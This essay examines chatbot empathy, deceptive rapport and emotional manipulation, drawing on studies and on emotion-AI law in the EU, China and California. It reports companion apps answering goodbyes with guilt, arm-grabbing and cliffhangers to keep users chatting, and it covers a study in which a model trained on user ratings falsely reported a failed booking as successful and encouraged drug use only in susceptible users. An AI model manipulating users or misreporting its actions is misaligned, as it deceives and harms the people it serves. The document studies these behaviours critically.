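Manipulation and deceptive rapport can occur separately. A user who is certain that a chatbot feels nothing can still be manipulated by a cliffhanger. A widow who believes that her chatbot loves her may be wrong about something important, even if the chatbot never influences what she does.

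### Three cases

A bank's chatbot closes a dead customer's account and writes to his daughter, "We're very sorry for your loss." She is unlikely to think the software is grieving, so this is ordinary politeness. If it wrote "I cried when I read about your father" and she felt cared for because she believed it, that would be deceptive rapport. Offering her an expensive loan because recently bereaved people compare prices less carefully would be manipulation, even if the offer were entirely accurate.

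If a companion app's character answers a goodbye with "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!", the reply is manipulative because it uses unwarranted guilt to change what the user does. But some users may enjoy the pleading as part of a story, much as people enjoy horror films. That objection seems right if they chose the story, for example by choosing to chat with a clingy vampire, and the pleading stops when they stop role-playing.

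The last case is a maths tutor that infers from a pupil's pauses and mistakes that she is frustrated, then slows down and sets an easier problem. The pupil may not notice the change. This example suggests that hidden influence isn't always manipulative, because the tutor doesn't claim to care, the change serves the pupil's own goal, and she probably wouldn't mind finding out about it. But she or her parents could reasonably object if the developer used the same estimate of her frustration to time an advert for the paid version. The system infers her emotion in the same way in both cases, so the difference is in how the developer uses the result.

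### What people believe about a chatbot's empathy

Many users don't seem to have the false beliefs that deceptive rapport requires. Almost all the people interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026) described a chatbot's empathy as programmed imitation. One said that "you kind of get to fake yourself into believing" the empathy is real, because that is more comforting. This is more like watching a film than being defrauded.

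How heard people feel depends partly on whether they believe a person or an AI wrote the reply. In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak gave people who had described a difficult situation a reply written by either a person or an AI. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human replies did, but the same replies made them feel less heard when labelled as AI-written.

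Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, tested how labelling a reply as human or AI affects people's response to it, in nine experiments with 6,282 participants. Every reply came from an AI, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written it. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The effect came mainly from replies that emphasised caring about the participant and sharing their feelings. Participants who suspected that the supposed human author had used AI rated the replies lower.

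Labelling a reply as AI-written does lower its empathy ratings, but only modestly. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated one of the experiments with a newer model and 272 participants. Replies labelled as human averaged 9.2 out of 10 for empathy, and those labelled as AI averaged 8.5. The difference was 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 in the original. The AI label clearly lowered ratings of how far the responder shared the feeling and cared, but its effect on ratings of understanding was too small to be sure of. People seem fairly willing to believe that an AI understands them, but less willing to believe that it cares.

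The 0.7-point gap roughly measures how much of the perceived empathy depends on believing that a person wrote the reply. A company that passed off AI replies as human would gain that much through deception, though the replies keep most of their rating when readers know an AI wrote them.

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports four experiments in which outside readers preferred AI replies even to those of trained crisis responders. But these readers weren't the people who needed support, and a short written message leaves out most of what a friend can offer.

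In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose between human and AI replies and told them truthfully which was which. In the first three studies, participants imagined situations such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had died in his sleep. They chose a human reply 57% to 62% of the time, yet rated the AI replies they chose higher than the human ones. The gap was about 0.9 points on a seven-point scale when undergraduates wrote the human replies, but only about 0.2 when the researchers used human replies selected for quality.

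Participants also thought the AI replies had taken more effort. This complicates Perry's argument that empathy matters partly because it takes effort from the giver. Apparent effort can evidently comfort people even when no one has made that effort, which is roughly what a defender of her view would call deceptive.

Whether people choose to talk to an AI also affects how they rate it. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a stranger or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one for a five-minute chat. Most chose the AI, perhaps because they expected a stranger to judge them. Only participants who had chosen the AI rated it clearly above the human, although another model scored its replies as equally empathetic whether or not participants had chosen it. So some of the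 AI's advantage comes from users' existing preferences.

### How companion apps answer a goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) looked for manipulation in chatbots' replies when users tried to leave. They counted a reply as manipulative if it fell into one of six categories, such as making the user feel they were leaving too soon, implying that leaving would hurt the chatbot, or ignoring the goodbye.

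Researchers tested six popular chatbot apps in 200 conversations each, with GPT-4o playing the user. After four exchanges GPT-4o sent a goodbye message, and two of the researchers judged whether the app's reply was manipulative. The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation, produced none.

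The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps, and including Flourish lowers it to 31%. Both figures are shares of goodbyes, and users said goodbye in only about 12% to 23% of the real conversations the researchers examined. Still, the replies appeared after very brief contact, and Flourish's result shows that developers can avoid them.

To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 people chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye, and receive one of six answers. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

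| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further time spent |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| Says it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds |
| Grabs the user's arm in the story | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Says it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 seconds |

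Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message. Anger explained some of the extra messages participants sent after the other types, as when they complained about being grabbed. Enjoyment didn't explain why participants stayed. Guilt made no measurable difference either, though it might in a relationship that had lasted longer than 15 minutes.

Politeness helps explain the rest. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued. In three-quarters of them the participant repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% the participant replied courteously. One person whom the character had "grabbed" offered to come back after eight that evening. The habit of not walking out on someone could keep these people talking even if they didn't believe the companion had feelings.

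An extra 80 seconds is a small harm, and people spend some of it just asking what the "one more thing" was. The pleading and coercive messages also made people more likely to say they would stop using an app, so companies have some reason to drop them. Companies have less reason to drop the cliffhanger, because it kept people longest and few reacted badly.

### Training on approval, and whether deception requires intent

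De Freitas and colleagues didn't show that any company planned these replies. A model could have learned them from clingy characters in fiction, or from training that rewarded longer conversations.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how training could produce such behaviour without anyone planning it. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B, a small and now old model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

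In another setting, users of a therapy chatbot wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the change. Filtering the training data stopped the lies in the booking task, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

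Whether the false booking message counts as deception depends on whether deception requires intent. A signpost turned round by the wind misleads walkers, but we wouldn't normally say it deceives them. But biologists call some orchids deceptive because they attract male bees by resembling females. The orchid intends nothing, but the resemblance evolved because it fools bees. By that standard, the booking message is deceptive, because training reinforced it for giving users a false belief. The bank's condolence isn't, because companies use such phrases without needing anyone to believe them literally.

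The model's written reasoning doesn't settle whether it had an intention. It usually justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing, and sometimes said it was willing to deceive users for their own good. But Williams and colleagues caution that this reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The orchid standard is easier to apply, because researchers can compare a model's behaviour before and after training. Intent still matters for blame, and a developer who learns of the behaviour and doesn't correct it is leaving it in place intentionally.

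### Why accuracy can increase the risk

A model must read people well to gain approval by exploiting them. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are susceptible, and they approve of harmful encouragement 90% of the time and of honest advice 30% of the time. The other 980 approve of harmful encouragement 10% of the time and of honest advice 80% of the time.

A model that is honest with everyone gets 790 approvals on average. One that identifies the susceptible users perfectly, and encourages only them, gets 802. But if it finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else, it gets only about 732, so training would favour honesty. In general, the gain from targeting is

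G = 20 × 0.6 × s − 980 × 0.7 × f,

where s is the share of susceptible users the model finds and f is the share of other users it wrongly flags. Even if it finds them all, targeting pays only when f is below about 1.7%.

Better emotion reading can therefore make exploitation profitable, and it can also hide the exploitation, because the system gives good advice to the people who would otherwise have complained. Poor emotion reading causes a different kind of harm. A tutor that mistakes concentration for frustration will hold back a pupil who was doing well, and an employer's system may mark a tired worker as hostile. A system can do either kind of harm without feeling anything, just as a fraudster can spot a lonely person without feeling lonely.

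Accuracy in reading emotions would also let a well-designed system help. A chatbot that recognised the fear behind "I'm fine" could ask a gentle question or suggest calling a friend. The outcome depends on whether the developer rewards the system for the user's approval, for time spent chatting, or for something closer to the user's interests.

### What a month with a chatbot does

The best evidence on deceptive rapport over time comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They steered a Llama model to be more or less "relationship-seeking", which included simulating emotion and claiming to have had experiences. They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions for short conversations every weekday for four weeks.

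In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions of the AI 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But users of the relationship-seeking versions were 6 points sadder when conversations ended and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one additional person came to want the AI more while liking it less.

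Kirk and colleagues call this pattern a signal of dependency, which may be a little strong, since people can also be sad when something they only moderately enjoyed ends. The relationship-seeking versions had no discernible effect on emotional or social health. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

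After a month, users of the relationship-seeking versions also scored 5 points higher on a measure of belief that AI is conscious and has feelings, though most participants still thought it wasn't conscious. A single conversation had no clear effect. A model's claim to have had a childhood is false whether or not AI could be conscious. Simulated warmth can apparently encourage some of the beliefs that deceptive rapport depends on, even in people who start out sceptical.

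Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Those assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot, than those who could talk about anything. People who used it more were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, but this is only a correlation, and lonely people may use chatbots more. Loneliness fell slightly overall, but without a group that used no chatbot, the researchers couldn't tell why.

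Shi and colleagues analysed the same 981 people's preferences. The share who would choose to discuss personal issues with AI rose from 25% to 32%, while the share who would choose a person fell from 82% to 77% (participants could choose both). The shift towards AI was 12 percentage points among those assigned personal topics and absent among those assigned impersonal ones. These are stated preferences, so the participants may not have confided in their friends any less.

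Other evidence is mixed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites experiments in which companions reduced loneliness for a while, especially when users felt heard. It also cites work suggesting that longer use can deepen disconnection from other people.

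A few weeks of moderate use, then, seems to do the average adult little good or harm. But these trials are poorly suited to detecting serious harm to a few vulnerable people, which is what Williams and colleagues' experiment gives most reason to fear.

### The case for emotionally capable AI

Michael Inzlicht and others argue that the debate pays too much attention to whether AI empathy is real. In Wenger and colleagues' account of the argument, it may matter more whether the person feels comforted and has their needs met. AI doesn't tire of other people's troubles or avoid them, the quality of its empathy is fairly consistent, and it is available to people who have nobody else. Human empathy also tends to favour friends and people like ourselves.

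The argument is strongest when the realistic alternative is no support at all. Someone who can't sleep after a bereavement may not want to wake a friend at three in the morning. Others fear being judged, and the people who chose AI in Shi and colleagues' experiments expected it to be much less judgmental than a stranger. If people like these know they are talking to a chatbot and feel better afterwards, it is hard to see who is wronged.

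But empathy does more than comfort people. A friend who hears about a bereavement may turn up with food, or notice a month later that something is still wrong. A user who mistakes a chatbot's sympathy for that kind of commitment could neglect the people who would provide it. Shi and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could encourage users in emotional conversations to contact other people too. That would keep most of the benefit Inzlicht describes, although a company that earns money from the time users spend with its chatbot has little incentive to do it.

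### What the law covers

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, according to the law firm Cooley. In a recital, the legislators cited "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of such systems, including limited reliability, specificity and generalisability, criteria that Barrett and colleagues also applied to faces. They also mentioned the imbalance of power between employers and staff, or schools and pupils. More accurate systems would weaken the scientific objection but perhaps strengthen the one about power, since a worker has more to fear from a boss who can really tell when she is resentful.

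The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as faces and voices, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines apply the same limit to the ban. Typing rhythm counts as biometric data, but the words a person types don't. A school therefore can't use a tutor that detects frustration through a webcam, but the ban doesn't cover one that detects it from a pupil's written answers, even though language models infer emotions best from text.

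Elsewhere, emotion recognition can count as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk assessment. The Digital Omnibus amendments, in force since late July 2026, moved the high-risk deadlines to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The new date for systems involving biometrics is 2 December 2027, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

The Act also bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The distortion can be the objective or the effect, so regulators needn't always prove that a company intended it. A chatbot pleading once with a user not to leave would hardly cause significant harm, but months of such pleading with a vulnerable user might. Separate rules require companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, and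 to tell them when they are exposed to emotion recognition.

China regulates emotional chatbots more directly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a December 2025 draft regulation that targeted addiction and other psychological harms from AI that engages in "emotional interaction with humans". It would have required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence, and to let users leave without obstruction. The draft therefore treated emotion detection as a safety measure, whereas the EU restricts some uses of it as unreliable and intrusive.

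The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other authorities adopted the final measures on 10 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The measures took effect on 15 July. The law firm Latham & Watkins explains that providers must file a safety assessment before launching a service, and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) lists three main duties: telling users that they are talking to a chatbot, having protocols against harmful content such as encouragement of suicide, and reporting annually to the state. The reporting duty starts in July 2027. The law also has specific protections for minors and lets injured people sue, according to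 the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. On 31 August 2026, the state Assembly passed SB 1119, a children's safety bill that would amend SB 243, and sent it back to the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119*.

Telling users that a chatbot is an AI prevents the plainest deception, which is that a person is writing to them. It does less to prevent the belief that the chatbot cares. It also does little about the cliffhanger, since the participants who stayed to hear one more thing already knew they were talking to an AI.
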